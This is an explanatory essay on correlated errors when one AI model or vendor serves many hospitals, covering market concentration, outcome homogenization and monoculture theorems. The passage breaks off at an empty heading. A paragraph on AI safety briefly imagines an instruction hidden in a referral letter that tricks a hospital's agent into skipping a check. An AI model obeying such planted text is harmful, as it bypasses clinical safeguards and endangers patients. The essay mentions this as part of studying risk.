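# Correlated errors when one AI model serves an entire health system

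## What it means for one model to serve a health system

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate which patients will deteriorate, flag findings on scans, summarise medical records, and draft notes and letters. Each tool runs on a model, a program that has been fitted to large amounts of past data and turns information about a new patient into a score, a label or text. A health system (a group of hospitals and clinics under one management or, more loosely, all the hospitals in a country) can run the same model everywhere or different models in different places. If it runs the same model everywhere, a patient who gets a wrong answer at one clinic will probably get the same wrong answer at the next.

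Researchers call this monoculture, a term from farming, where one blight can ruin a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, used it for many decision-makers who all rely on the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, keep close to that sense, include medicine among the fields concerned, and call the opposite state polyculture. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) defines monoculture more widely, to include decision-makers who rely on similar datasets or similar models. Two hospitals that buy from rival sellers form a polyculture under the narrow definition but may not under the wide one, because rival products can contain the same parts. The wide definition is more useful for safety, so monoculture here means that many institutions make all decisions of one kind with the same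 model or with models built from the same parts. Polyculture means that different institutions make that kind of decision with different models.

The worry about monoculture is that errors will be correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases, or at the same time, more often than independent errors would. Two models err independently when knowing that one was wrong about a patient doesn't change the probability that the other was too.

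Correlated errors are a different problem from an outage, although both come from dependence on one supplier. In 2024 a ransomware attack disabled Change Healthcare, a company that handles claims and payments for much of US health care. *Understanding the Risks and Benefits of Implementing AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Systems* (Nabi, Staynings and colleagues, 2025) describes the company as a single point of failure for thousands of providers and pharmacies. Staff could see that the service was down, whereas a wrong answer from a working model looks like any other answer.

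### The layers at which hospitals share a model

Two hospitals can have any of the following in common, and having one in common does not imply the rest:

- the product, such as the same sepsis alert from the same seller
- the base model, meaning a large general model on which several products run, including products from different sellers
- the training data, or the labels that told the model during training which past patients had the disease
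- the configuration: alert thresholds, instructions to the model, and which features are on
- the update, when a seller or base-model provider changes the software for all its customers together
- the record system that feeds the model its information about the patient

A hospital's purchasing department can see the product it is buying more easily than the base model underneath. For example, Epic Systems makes the most widely used electronic health record in US hospitals. In April 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced that Epic would build generative features on Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models. Seth Hain, an Epic executive, said in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that, to draft replies to patients, Epic built privacy controls and display rules around an existing language model instead of training its own.

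Other sellers use the same supplier. OpenAI (2026) lists Abridge, Ambience and EliseAI among the health companies that build on its models. Abridge and Ambience make tools that write the clinical note from a recording of the visit, and Abridge reports a 25% relative improvement on one of its quality measures from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI also sells ChatGPT for Healthcare directly to hospital groups, including HCA Healthcare, AdventHealth and Cedars-Sinai. So a hospital could get its message drafts from Epic, its visit notes from Abridge and its literature searches from OpenAI under three contracts, and rely on one family of models for all of them. Whether it does in a given month depends on which model each seller is using, and sellers change models. Sellers can also share components below the base model. According to In Business Madison's *Epic UGM*, Microsoft, which sells a note-taking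 assistant called Dragon Copilot, was working with Epic to bring the core Dragon technology into Epic's own charting tool.

The insurance industry has the same problem. Blier-Wong (2026) writes in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* that a fallback from a different vendor may have the same defect as the original model, so changing vendors may not reduce the exposure. He also notes that firms adapt a common model to their own data and add different calculations on top of it, so sharing a model does not by itself prove that they make identical decisions.

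Models that share no code can still make the same errors if they learn from the same data. Epic's clearest example is Curiosity, a family of models that forecast a patient's future health events. Epic trained it on deidentified records of more than 300 million patients in Cosmos, a database that pools records from Epic's customers (Epic, 2026). If doctors across those hospitals have tended to record some condition late, or under the wrong code, any model trained on the pooled records is liable to learn the same pattern. Shared labels can have the same effect. Two companies might each build a sepsis model from scratch but both use billing codes to identify who had sepsis. Both models would then inherit whatever the codes leave out, and their agreement about a patient would be weaker evidence than it looks.

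Configuration can make hospitals' AI systems more different or more alike. Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has left 50 of Epic's AI features off for now and plans to introduce them gradually under clinical oversight, according to *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026). Another Epic hospital may have all 50 running. But Epic has 120 AI features that customers can use as delivered, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), and a small hospital with few technical staff will presumably keep most of the default settings. Epic's new Agent Factory also lets hospitals share the AI agents they build, so one hospital's configuration can spread to others.

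Model updates and record systems affect every application downstream. When a customer adopts a new version of a base model, the outputs of several applications can change on the same day. Blier-Wong notes that a provider can also change how much computation goes into each answer without changing the version number customers see, so earlier test results no longer apply. If a laboratory interface starts sending potassium results to the record system in the wrong field, a deterioration score, a drug-dosing alert and a generated summary will all work from a missing potassium value, even if they come from three sellers with unrelated models.

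### How concentrated US hospitals are in 2026

The best current figures for record systems come from KLAS Research, a firm that surveys health IT customers. At the end of 2025, Epic held 43.7% of the US acute care hospital market, up from 42.3% a year earlier, and 56.9% of hospital beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Oracle Health followed with 21.9% of hospitals, then Meditech with 14.7%, TruBridge with 7.6% and Altera Digital Health with 2.9%. Epic's share of beds exceeds its share of hospitals because its customers tend to be large. KLAS Research's *Uncertainty on Multiple Fronts Slowed EHR Purchases* describes the data as directionally correct but notes that Oracle Health declined to supply a list of its new contracts, so the figures may somewhat understate Oracle Health's gains among small hospitals.

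Economists measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares of all sellers. *A problem of Epic proportion* (Abulibdeh, Crowson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index for US hospital record systems rose from 1,452 in 2012 to more than 2,500 in 2018, passing the paper's threshold for a highly concentrated market. The hospital shares above give an index of about 2,670 before counting the smallest sellers.

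Abulibdeh and colleagues give several causes for Epic's spread. A 2009 federal law offered $27 billion in incentives to hospitals that adopted electronic records, and Epic already had a record of large installations that worked. Hospitals with the same vendor are more than five times as likely to exchange patient data, so each new customer makes the next more likely. Leaving Epic costs a large health system from hundreds of millions of dollars to over a billion. Abulibdeh and colleagues criticize Epic, but they grant that hospitals chose it freely, often for good reasons.

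The record vendor is also the main source of hospital AI. In the most recent federal survey, from 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI (models that produce a risk score or a classification) inside their record system. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of those hospitals had at least some models from their record vendor, about half had models from third parties, and half had models they had built themselves. The survey did not record which of these models did the same job. Adoption was 90% among hospitals with the market-leading vendor and 50% among the rest. It was 86% among hospitals in multi-hospital systems and 37% among independent ones, so the hospitals most likely to use these models are also the ones most likely to choose them as a group.

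Generative AI came later and has spread fast. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that 31.5% of hospitals had generative AI inside the record system in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year. Fierce Healthcare reports that, by Epic's count, more than 85% of its customers used some Epic AI by March 2026, and that more than 300 organisations were using Epic's record summaries that August. Twenty organisations are testing Curiosity. Epic plans to ship it as part of the record system in March 2027, and any customer that contributes records to Cosmos will be able to use it.

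The market for note-taking tools has many sellers, but a few products dominate it. Epic's marketplace listed twelve of these tools in June 2025. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of hospitals on Epic had adopted at least one or were installing it, and that three products (DAX Copilot, Abridge and ThinkAndor) made up more than 80% of the installations. The study assigned adoption to whole health systems, so it probably counts some hospitals that had not yet started using the tool.

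So the United States as a whole has a few large suppliers and no single model. But for a patient who stays within one health system, the record system, many of the risk scores and the record summaries may all come from one company. The figures above don't measure concentration among base models, which could well be higher.

### Three ways for errors to line up

Correlated errors can reach patients along three routes, and a health system can suffer from one of them without the others.

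A model's errors can recur throughout one patient's care. For example, a woman with an unusual form of heart attack might get a low risk score in the emergency department. The summary her cardiologist reads then leaves out the same symptom the score ignored. The next day she goes to another hospital, where the same score sends her home again. Each step looks like a new chance to catch the mistake, but the same omission recurs. A shared error, which engineers also call a double fault, occurs when two readers, whether two models or a clinician and a model, both get a case wrong. A systemic failure occurs when every decision-maker available to the patient gets the case wrong. Outcome homogenization measures the extent to which the same people in a population receive bad outcomes from all decision-makers. Clinicians can share the model's errors because of automation bias, the tendency of people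 to accept a machine's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag.

The same error can also affect different patients at different hospitals. Suppose that the same form of heart attack affects 500 people a year, each of whom goes once to one of forty hospitals. If all forty run the model that cannot recognise it, all 500 are at risk, although each hospital sees only twelve or thirteen of them. The errors are correlated across similar patients at different hospitals. They are not shared errors in the sense just given, because no patient has had two readers.

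Finally, errors can be correlated in time. If a seller ships a faulty update or a laboratory changes its units, the model starts from that hour to fail patients who may have nothing clinical in common. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several supposedly separate parts fail, and a common-mode failure if the parts also fail in the same way. Different models can fail together too, as three did in the potassium example above because one feed supplied them all. Even a model that one hospital built and shares with nobody can fail the same patient at every visit.

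### Why sharing need not raise the error rate

None of this means that a shared model makes more mistakes. The expected number of misses in a population is the sum of each patient's individual chance of a miss, and that sum comes out the same whether the misses tend to coincide or not. What sharing changes is the spread around the average. (There are settings where it lowers quality as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when many decision-makers screen applicants with one algorithm, the decisions taken together can get worse even though the algorithm is the more accurate choice for each of them alone. Their setting is the selection of applicants for jobs or loans, which differs from reading one patient's scan.)

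Suppose a rare presentation affects 500 patients in a health system. Any model the system might buy has a 10% chance of missing all of them and a 90% chance of recognising all of them, and nobody can tell in advance which models will miss them.

With one model for everyone, the expected number of misses is 0.1 × 500 = 50, but the actual number is either 0, with probability 90%, or 500, with probability 10%. The standard deviation is 500 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 150.

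If ten independent models serve 50 patients each, and each model has a 10% chance of being blind, the expected number of missed patients is still 10 × 0.1 × 50 = 50. The standard deviation falls by a factor of √10, to about 47. All 500 patients are missed only if all ten models are blind, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening. But the chance that no patient is missed also falls, from 90% to 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The most likely outcome, with a probability of 39%, is that exactly one model is blind and misses its 50 patients.

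Using ten models instead of one replaces a small chance of a very large failure with a larger chance of a smaller one. The average harm is the same either way, so the choice depends on whether harm is worse when it comes in a cluster.

The result depends on what kind of error the 10% describes. Suppose instead that every model can recognise the presentation but misses it at random in one such patient in ten. A single shared model would then miss about 50 patients, give or take 7, and so would ten different models. Sharing a model matters when errors are systematic, meaning that the model repeats them with the same kind of patient.

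The benefit of using several models also depends on the models being independent, which real ones may not be. If the blindness of any two models has a correlation of ρ (0 for independent models, 1 for copies), the standard deviation with ten models is 150 × √((1 + 9ρ)/10). At ρ = 0.5 that is 111, compared with 47 for independent models, so most of the benefit is lost.

### Diversity between sites and diversity within a case

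The ten models in the example give the health system diversity between sites, meaning that different hospitals use different models and only one model assesses each patient. The other nine models don't help a patient whose hospital uses a blind model. Diversity within a case means that two or more different readers assess the same patient. It lowers the expected number of misses, which diversity between sites cannot do.

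If one of the 500 patients gets a second opinion from the same model, the chance that both readings miss is still 10%, because the model repeats its error. If the second opinion comes from an independent model, the chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. This product is the independence baseline, the rate of shared errors to expect if the readers erred independently. Observed rates of shared error are hard to interpret without it. If two models in this example missed the same patient 4% of the time, that would be much better than the 10% for a single model but four times the independence baseline.

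| Arrangement for the 500 patients | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Chance of no misses | Chance of 500 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model everywhere | 50 | 150 | 90% | 10% |
| Ten independent models, 50 patients each | 50 | 47 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| The same two independent models read every patient | 5 | 50 | 99% | 1% |

The figures in the bottom row assume that staff act whenever either model raises an alarm, which means staff must work through the false alarms from both. The row also shows that using two different models on each case still leaves some clustering of errors, because the pair misses either nobody or all 500. An ensemble, which combines several models into one system that gives a single answer, has the same limitation. If every hospital runs the same ensemble, the health system is still a monoculture, even though several models assess each patient.

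A diversity requirement is a rule or contract term that obliges a health system either to use more than one model or to show that its checks fail independently. The two are easy to confuse. A system that used one model in its northern hospitals and another in its southern hospitals would meet the first requirement without giving any patient a second reader.

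## The case that a shared model is a hazard in itself

Critics of shared models object that when many hospitals, banks or employers rely on the same one, a person it misjudges loses the chance that the next decision-maker will see the case differently. They object even though the model may be more accurate than anything it replaced. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has done much of the work on this subject. In the abstract of a talk at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (*AI4Society Seminar*, 2025), she grants that mistakes are inevitable but thinks it fortunate that human mistakes usually vary, whereas a shared model can wrongly reject the same person "again and again".

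The case draws on a theorem about decision quality, a moral argument about people rejected by every decision-maker, and experiments on models that share parts. Nearly all of this work concerns hiring and lending, and only some of it applies to medicine.

### How a better ranking can lead to worse choices

The theorem comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates itself, with errors independent of the other firm's, or it can use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for every firm that uses it.

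A small hospital example shows what can go wrong. Suppose two intensive-care units each have one free bed, and three patients are waiting. One patient needs a bed urgently. The other two are less urgent, though one needs a bed slightly more than the other. The units choose in random order, and each wants to admit the urgent patient.

The calculation also needs a model of ranking errors. One of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which each pair of patients in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a factor φ, so a larger φ means a more accurate ranking. If φ is 2 for each unit's own ranking and 2.15 for the shared one, a unit's own ranking puts the urgent patient first 57.1% of the time, and the shared ranking does so 59.5% of the time.

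| Rankings in use | Each unit's chance of admitting the urgent patient | Chance that the urgent patient gets no bed |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit uses its own | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| One unit uses the shared ranking, the other its own | 45.8% with the shared ranking, 43.4% with its own | 10.8% |
| Both units use the shared ranking | 43.6% | 12.9% |

Switching to the shared ranking raises a unit's chance from 44.2% to 45.8% if the other unit uses its own ranking, and from 43.4% to 43.6% if the other has already switched. So each unit does better by switching, whatever the other does. But once both have switched, each has a 43.6% chance, lower than the 44.2% they started with, and the urgent patient goes without a bed more often.

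The loss comes entirely from the second choice. When the first unit overlooks the urgent patient, a second unit with its own ranking picks that patient out of the remaining two 73% of the time. With the shared ranking, it does so only 68% of the time, because it is using the same list that wrongly placed someone above the urgent patient. Using one ranking of each kind gives the lowest risk in the table, 10.8%.

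Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the result to Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968. A new road can make everyone's journey longer. Each driver saves time by taking it whatever the others do, but when all of them take it, traffic is slower than before, and no driver can gain by going back alone. Similarly, each unit gains by adopting the shared ranking, but both are worse off when both adopt it. The drivers are slowed by congestion, while the units do worse because they repeat each other's mistakes.

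The general theorem needs two conditions:

- If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the runner-up on that list. This makes a fresh ranking more useful to the second firm than the remainder of a list the first firm has used.
- The firm that chooses second does better when the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking, since a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

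The proof relies on a tipping point in the algorithm's accuracy. Suppose one firm already uses the algorithm. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the other firm's own ranking, the other firm would keep its own, by the first condition. If the algorithm were almost perfect, the other firm would switch. At some accuracy in between, the other firm is indifferent. Let U(H) be a firm's expected utility when it chooses first with its own ranking, U(AH) its expected utility when it chooses second with its own ranking after a rival that used the algorithm, and U(HH) the same after a rival that used its own ranking. At the tipping point, two firms that both use the algorithm get U(H) + U(AH) in total. Two firms that both use their own rankings get U(H) + U(HH), which is more because U(HH) exceeds U(AH) by the second condition. A very slightly more accurate algorithm gives each firm a strict reason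 to adopt it, but leaves both worse off than if they had both used their own rankings.

The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but not in every plausible model of error. In the Plackett–Luce model, each place on the list is in effect a fresh draw from the remaining candidates, so the second firm does as well by reading further down the first firm's list as by making its own. With fifteen candidates and one common type of noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan found a case in which the second firm does better by copying the first firm's list.

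The losses in the worked examples are also small. In one with three candidates, sharing reduced total value by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. In the intensive-care example, the trap exists only if the shared ranking puts the urgent patient first between about 59.2% and 61.7% of the time. At least one unit has reason to keep its own ranking if the shared one is less accurate than that, and the gain outweighs the repeated mistakes if it is more accurate. The theorem therefore gives little reason to avoid a model that is much better than what hospitals have now.

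Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, set an upper limit on the loss. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 theorem.) They proved that when firms choose their sources of advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, for any number of firms and sources. They call this reassuring, but half is a weak guarantee for intensive care. The proof also requires every ranking to be more likely than not to put any two candidates in the right order. A model that cannot recognise some form of heart attack violates this requirement, because it will usually rank those patients below less urgent ones. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as rankings depart further from the requirement, and that there is no guarantee if the departure is unlimited. The guarantee is therefore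 weakest for systematic errors, which matter most when hospitals share a model.

### When an error follows a person everywhere

While the theorem is about the firms' results, Creel's moral argument, which she developed with the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, is about the people the firms reject. Hedden and Raghavan don't accept this line of objection, but they call it the most prominent one against monoculture.

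Creel and Hellman begin their argument by conceding that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces doesn't wrong the applicants it turns away. The rule is arbitrary in the sense they settle on after considering several: it serves the employer's own aims badly, since it loses good staff. But an employer owes strangers no duty to pursue its own aims efficiently, and the rejected applicants can try elsewhere.

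When many employers use the same model, applicants rejected under a silly rule will face the same rule at the next employer. Models can acquire such rules by overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training data as if they were general patterns. For example, if only a handful of people in a lender's data went to a certain college and all of them defaulted, a model might reject everyone from that college. Applicants rejected by one bank could try another, but if every bank used the model, some people couldn't get credit at all. Creel and Hellman hold that exclusion on this scale does serious harm under many theories of justice and so needs a justification, which a rule that doesn't serve the lenders' purposes can't provide. They add that even a rule that does serve those purposes may not justify shutting someone out of everything.

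What they object to, then, is the repetition. A model can satisfy the usual statistical tests of fairness between groups and still fail the same individuals everywhere, because those individuals need not belong to any group that the tests cover. Their preferred remedy follows from this. Many problems have several models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people, so a lender could draw one of them at random for each decision. (They would also support limits on how much of a market one company's algorithms can dominate.)

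The argument applies only if decision-makers who share a model, or parts of one, fail the same people. Researchers can measure whether this happens.

### Measuring whether models fail the same people

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed the measure of outcome homogenization that later work builds on. For k models, it is

H = (share of people whom all k models fail) ÷ (failure rate of model 1 × … × failure rate of model k)

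The denominator is the independence baseline. H is 1 if the models fail people independently, more than 1 if they tend to fail the same people, and 0 if no person is failed by every model. The earlier pair of models jointly missed 4% of patients against a baseline of 1%, so its H is 4.

Bommasani and colleagues designed H to separate homogenization from accuracy, so it does not measure harm. Two copies of a model that fails 10% of patients have an H of 10, while two copies of a model that fails 1% have an H of 100, even though they fail a tenth as many people.

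A high H doesn't prove the models share anything, either. Suppose a fifth of scans are hard, and two unrelated readers each miss half of the hard scans and none of the easy ones. Each reader misses 10% of all scans, and both miss the same 5%, so H is 5 even though their errors on any given hard scan are independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline and on which models and cases the researcher includes.

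The component-sharing hypothesis is that more people will fail everywhere if decision-makers build their systems from the same components. Bommasani and colleagues tested it first for training data, using standard datasets about German loans, the US census and law students. They trained models for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance coverage, either all on the same people's records or each on a separate sample of the same population. Sharing records generally raised H, though not in every run. Error rates were nearly identical with and without sharing, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, H was also higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1.

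The results for shared base models were mixed. With photographs of celebrities, the researchers trained one model to detect earrings and another to detect necklaces. The pairs trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, though the researchers had expected them to be the least, and pairs built on CLIP, a base model for images, to be the most. They guess that both models in a from-scratch pair would learn the same quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training prevented this. With text, using a base model called RoBERTa, the pattern was closer to the prediction. Models that added only a final layer to the frozen base model were the most homogeneous. But retraining the whole base model gave about the same H as a lighter method that left 99.92% of its parameters unchanged.

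Knowing that two hospital products run on the same base model isn't enough to predict how often they will fail the same patients, because that also depends on how each seller adapted the model. A broad base model may even reduce shared errors if the alternative is for every seller to train on the same narrow dataset. The models tested were also small by current standards, and each did a different task from its partner, such as detecting earrings and detecting necklaces, which have less in common than two sepsis alerts on one base model.

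*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from deployed systems. It analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that had used pymetrics, a company that screened applicants by how they played online games. Most positions had their own model, but pymetrics made them all, and they drew on at least twelve of the same games. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than chance would produce. An applicant would have to apply for 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, whereas ten would be enough if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier study that had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, and found that its rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

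This supports Creel's claim that human decisions vary more, but with reservations. A rejection isn't necessarily an error, and some of the 4% may have suited none of the jobs they wanted, although a simulation showed that every applicant would have passed at least one pymetrics model. The comparison is also uneven because the earlier study used fictitious applicants. If their qualifications were similar, that alone could make the rejections look independent.

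*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why separate models trained on one dataset can fail together. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has an unusual presentation and several companies train on the same 10,000 records. There is a 37% chance the records contain no such patient. If so, none of the companies can learn from the data how to recognise one, and consulting all their models is closer to one try than to several. Lowering the 37% chance to 1% takes about 46,000 records.

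They distinguish this from errors that arise by chance during training, for example from the random numbers a training run starts with. Under a certain stability condition, retraining on the same data with fresh random numbers makes it exponentially less likely that all the resulting models fail the same person. One seller could therefore reduce some shared errors fairly cheaply by giving different hospitals models from different training runs, though this won't help with errors caused by the data.

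In medicine, conditions recorded under the wrong code are probably a bigger problem than patients missing from the data. A pool the size of Epic's would contain about 300 people with a one-in-a-million condition, but adding records doesn't correct a wrong code.

### The wider worry in AI safety

AI-safety researchers who study how many systems interact have a broader version of this concern. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, so AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) from many sellers will probably run on a few similar base models. Those agents would share security weaknesses as well as blind spots. If an instruction hidden in a referral letter tricked one hospital's agent into skipping a check, the same letter would probably work at other hospitals with the same base model.

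Agents also pass their output to each other. A summarising agent may omit a symptom, a triage agent may use that summary to decide how urgent the case is, and a scheduling agent may book the appointment accordingly. Testing each agent separately can miss failures in the chain as a whole. This concern is a reasonable extrapolation from other networks, such as power grids, but so far it is based more on argument and laboratory demonstrations than on hospital data.

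### Which conclusions carry over to medicine

Some medical decisions ration a fixed supply, such as donor organs, intensive-care beds or, in the short run, specialist appointments, so choosing one patient leaves another without. Diagnosis does not involve this trade-off, because telling one patient that she is having a heart attack does not prevent another from being diagnosed.

The theorem applies to rationed decisions if separate units choose from the same pool of patients and agree on what makes a patient a priority. Donor organ allocation meets the second requirement less well, because the best recipient depends on the organ. A health system that assigns all its beds centrally would avoid the Braess-style trap, because it bears the whole loss and can see that two rankings work better than one. It may still be able to use the theorem's logic. Kleinberg and Raghavan give the example of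 a committee with two posts to fill. If their first condition holds, the committee should make one appointment, then meet again and make a new ranking of the remaining candidates. A triage team with two beds might likewise do better to reassess the waiting patients before filling the second.

The exclusion argument is weaker here because, as Hedden and Raghavan reply, a fixed number of places leaves the same number of people without one whether hospitals share a model or use several. If twelve patients each need a bed and there are only ten, two will go without. The objection to a shared model therefore has to be that it excludes the wrong two patients, or that it excludes the same people every time.

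The theorem gives no reason to think that a shared diagnostic model lowers average accuracy, because it depends on a second chooser picking from what the first one left. The exclusion argument is stronger in diagnosis than in hiring. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, more people would get jobs when firms used different algorithms, but they set that case aside because it assumes that extra jobs appear. The number of diagnoses isn't fixed, so a second, different model can find patients whom the first one missed. The work on shared training data also applies to diagnosis, since neither H nor the result of Cohen and colleagues assumes a fixed number of places.

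Some tools are used both to aid diagnosis and to ration care. A deterioration score alerts staff to patients who may be getting worse, but it also serves to ration care when the response team has time to visit only the five highest-scoring patients that night.

Even for diagnosis, the analogy with job applicants is imperfect in two ways. First, an applicant may try ten employers in a month, but a patient with chest pain often goes to only one hospital, so a different model at another hospital wouldn't help them. Second, a diagnosis benefits the person who gets it only if it's correct, whereas a job offer nearly always does. If two independent models each raise a false alarm for 5% of healthy people, a healthy person assessed by both has almost a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With two copies of one model that repeats its errors, the chance stays at 5%. H leaves out the extra false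 alarms from independent models because it counts only the people whom every model gets wrong.

The moral argument also changes in medicine. Creel and Hellman could say that one arbitrary rejection wrongs nobody because an employer has no duty to act in an applicant's interest. A doctor has that duty to a patient, so a single careless or arbitrary misdiagnosis can wrong the patient even if it is never repeated. A shared model also takes away a remedy, because a second opinion may only repeat the first without the patient or the second doctor knowing it.

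## The case for one well-governed model

In a 2026 paper, Hedden and Manish Raghavan, who had earlier helped prove the theorem about shared rankings, conclude that some of the objections to monoculture fail and that the rest are not decisive. They write mainly about hiring and leave medicine to future work because its structure is different. The medical case for a single model therefore has to combine their arguments with older reasons for standardising care.

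In the strongest version of the proposal, a health system would choose the most accurate model it can find, or combine several into an ensemble, for everybody to use. It would test the result on its own patients and give one team the authority to change it or switch it off.

### Who misses out when places are limited

When the number of places is fixed, sharing a model changes who misses out but not how many people do. Critics can answer that who misses out matters, for instance if a shared model excluded a whole ethnic group. One algorithm is surely more likely to be biased against a group than ninety algorithms are.

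Hedden and Raghavan think this intuition rests on a miscount. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. If they share an algorithm, a candidate misses out only by ranking in the bottom ten. If each firm uses a different algorithm, a candidate in the bottom ten on every list still misses out, but so can many others. Even a candidate ranked second on every list gets no job if each list has a different candidate first. For three candidates and two firms, they find that a given candidate is left jobless in 2 of the 6 possible rankings with a shared algorithm and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings with separate ones, which is a third in both cases.

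The risk of excluding a whole group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. If each one ranks some group at the very bottom, though not necessarily the same group, sharing one algorithm is certain to exclude a group, while using several might not. If none is that biased, sharing one cannot exclude a whole group, but using several still could. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either case is more realistic.

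They are also unconvinced that a shared algorithm would reject the same people year after year. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, the firms hire A and C again, and B is rejected again. With one shared ranking, a different person is rejected whenever the bottom candidate changes.

Another version of the objection is about chances. The philosopher John Broome holds that people with equal claims to something indivisible should have equal chances of getting it, and that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the second part and suggest that fairness may simply require giving the good to those with the strongest claims. That seems right for an intensive-care bed if one patient clearly needs it more than another, but less clearly right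 if the model's scores for the two patients are almost the same.

One argument from research on hiring may be stronger in medicine. When employers use different models, people who send more applications get better matches, and those people tend to be wealthier. If hospitals used different models, the patients who could afford to travel for a second opinion would likewise benefit most.

### One ensemble for everyone

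Hedden and Raghavan take the argument from information more seriously. Several independent judges together have more information than any one of them, so a polyculture should choose better than a single model that is only about as accurate as each model in the polyculture. They reply that everyone could share an ensemble of the polyculture's models.

They tested this in a simulation with 1,000 candidates. Each candidate has a true value, which comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Firms see only estimates of it, with random noise of standard deviation 0.5. The simulation compared three arrangements:

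- ordinary monoculture, in which all firms see the same estimate
- polyculture, in which each firm has its own estimate with independent noise
- ensemble monoculture, in which all firms see the average of the estimates that the polyculture firms would have had

In one version, the firms hired one person each, in random order. In the other, each firm had ten jobs and all the firms made offers at once. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the ensemble produced the best hires in both versions and for every number of firms tested. Polyculture's hires were nearly as good, and the ordinary shared model's were somewhat worse. Polyculture and the ensemble started from the same information, but each polyculture firm used only its own part of it for each decision.

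If a score has noise variance s², the candidates it ranks highest are better than average by a fraction 1/√(1 + s²) of the margin a perfect ranking would achieve. That fraction is 89% for one model with s² = 0.25. Averaging ten such models with independent noise cuts s² to 0.025 and raises the fraction to 99%. A single model would need to reduce s from 0.5 to about 0.16 to do as well.

However, the gain depends on the models' errors being independent. If the errors of any two of the ten models have a correlation of 0.5, s² falls only to 0.1375 and the fraction rises only to 94%, so more than half the benefit disappears. Hedden and Raghavan argue against polyculture by pointing out that human errors are correlated too, since hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. But correlated errors weaken an ensemble for the same reason.

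They also doubt that anyone could build such an ensemble in practice. An ensemble of hiring managers would need every manager's opinion of every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. Separate firms may collect different information, such as a personality test at one and social media posts at another, and the effort of gathering all of it centrally may outweigh the benefit.

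Hospitals have an advantage in one respect, because they can run two models on every chest X-ray without collecting new data. It is harder to combine a sepsis score that uses laboratory results with one that uses nurses' notes, or to average a percentage from one seller with a yes-or-no alert from another.

### What free choice can and cannot fix

Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition limits the damage from an ordinary shared model. If all of a firm's rivals rely on one algorithm, the firm can profit by looking for good candidates the algorithm overlooks. So a monoculture that lasts must be accurate enough that no firm gains much by leaving it.

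Formal support comes from Robert Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that selfish choices produce at least half the best possible total. The price of anarchy, which is economists' term for the ratio of the best total to the one selfish choices produce, is therefore at most two. Hedden and Raghavan add that this ratio can be much smaller outside pathological cases.

The bound applies to firms that are free to choose their ranking. Hedden and Raghavan contrast it with a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg in which firms in a monoculture must all use the same ranking. In that model, if the noise is well behaved, polyculture comes close to hiring only the best candidates as the number of firms grows, while the errors in the shared ranking all remain.

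Many hospitals are closer to the second situation. In a hospital group, head office may choose for everyone, and an independent hospital may find it too expensive to leave its records vendor. Competition also rewards hospitals less directly than it rewards employers. An employer who spots an overlooked engineer can hire them, but a hospital that catches heart attacks other hospitals miss may gain no patients, because the public can't easily see the difference.

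### Learning which treatment works

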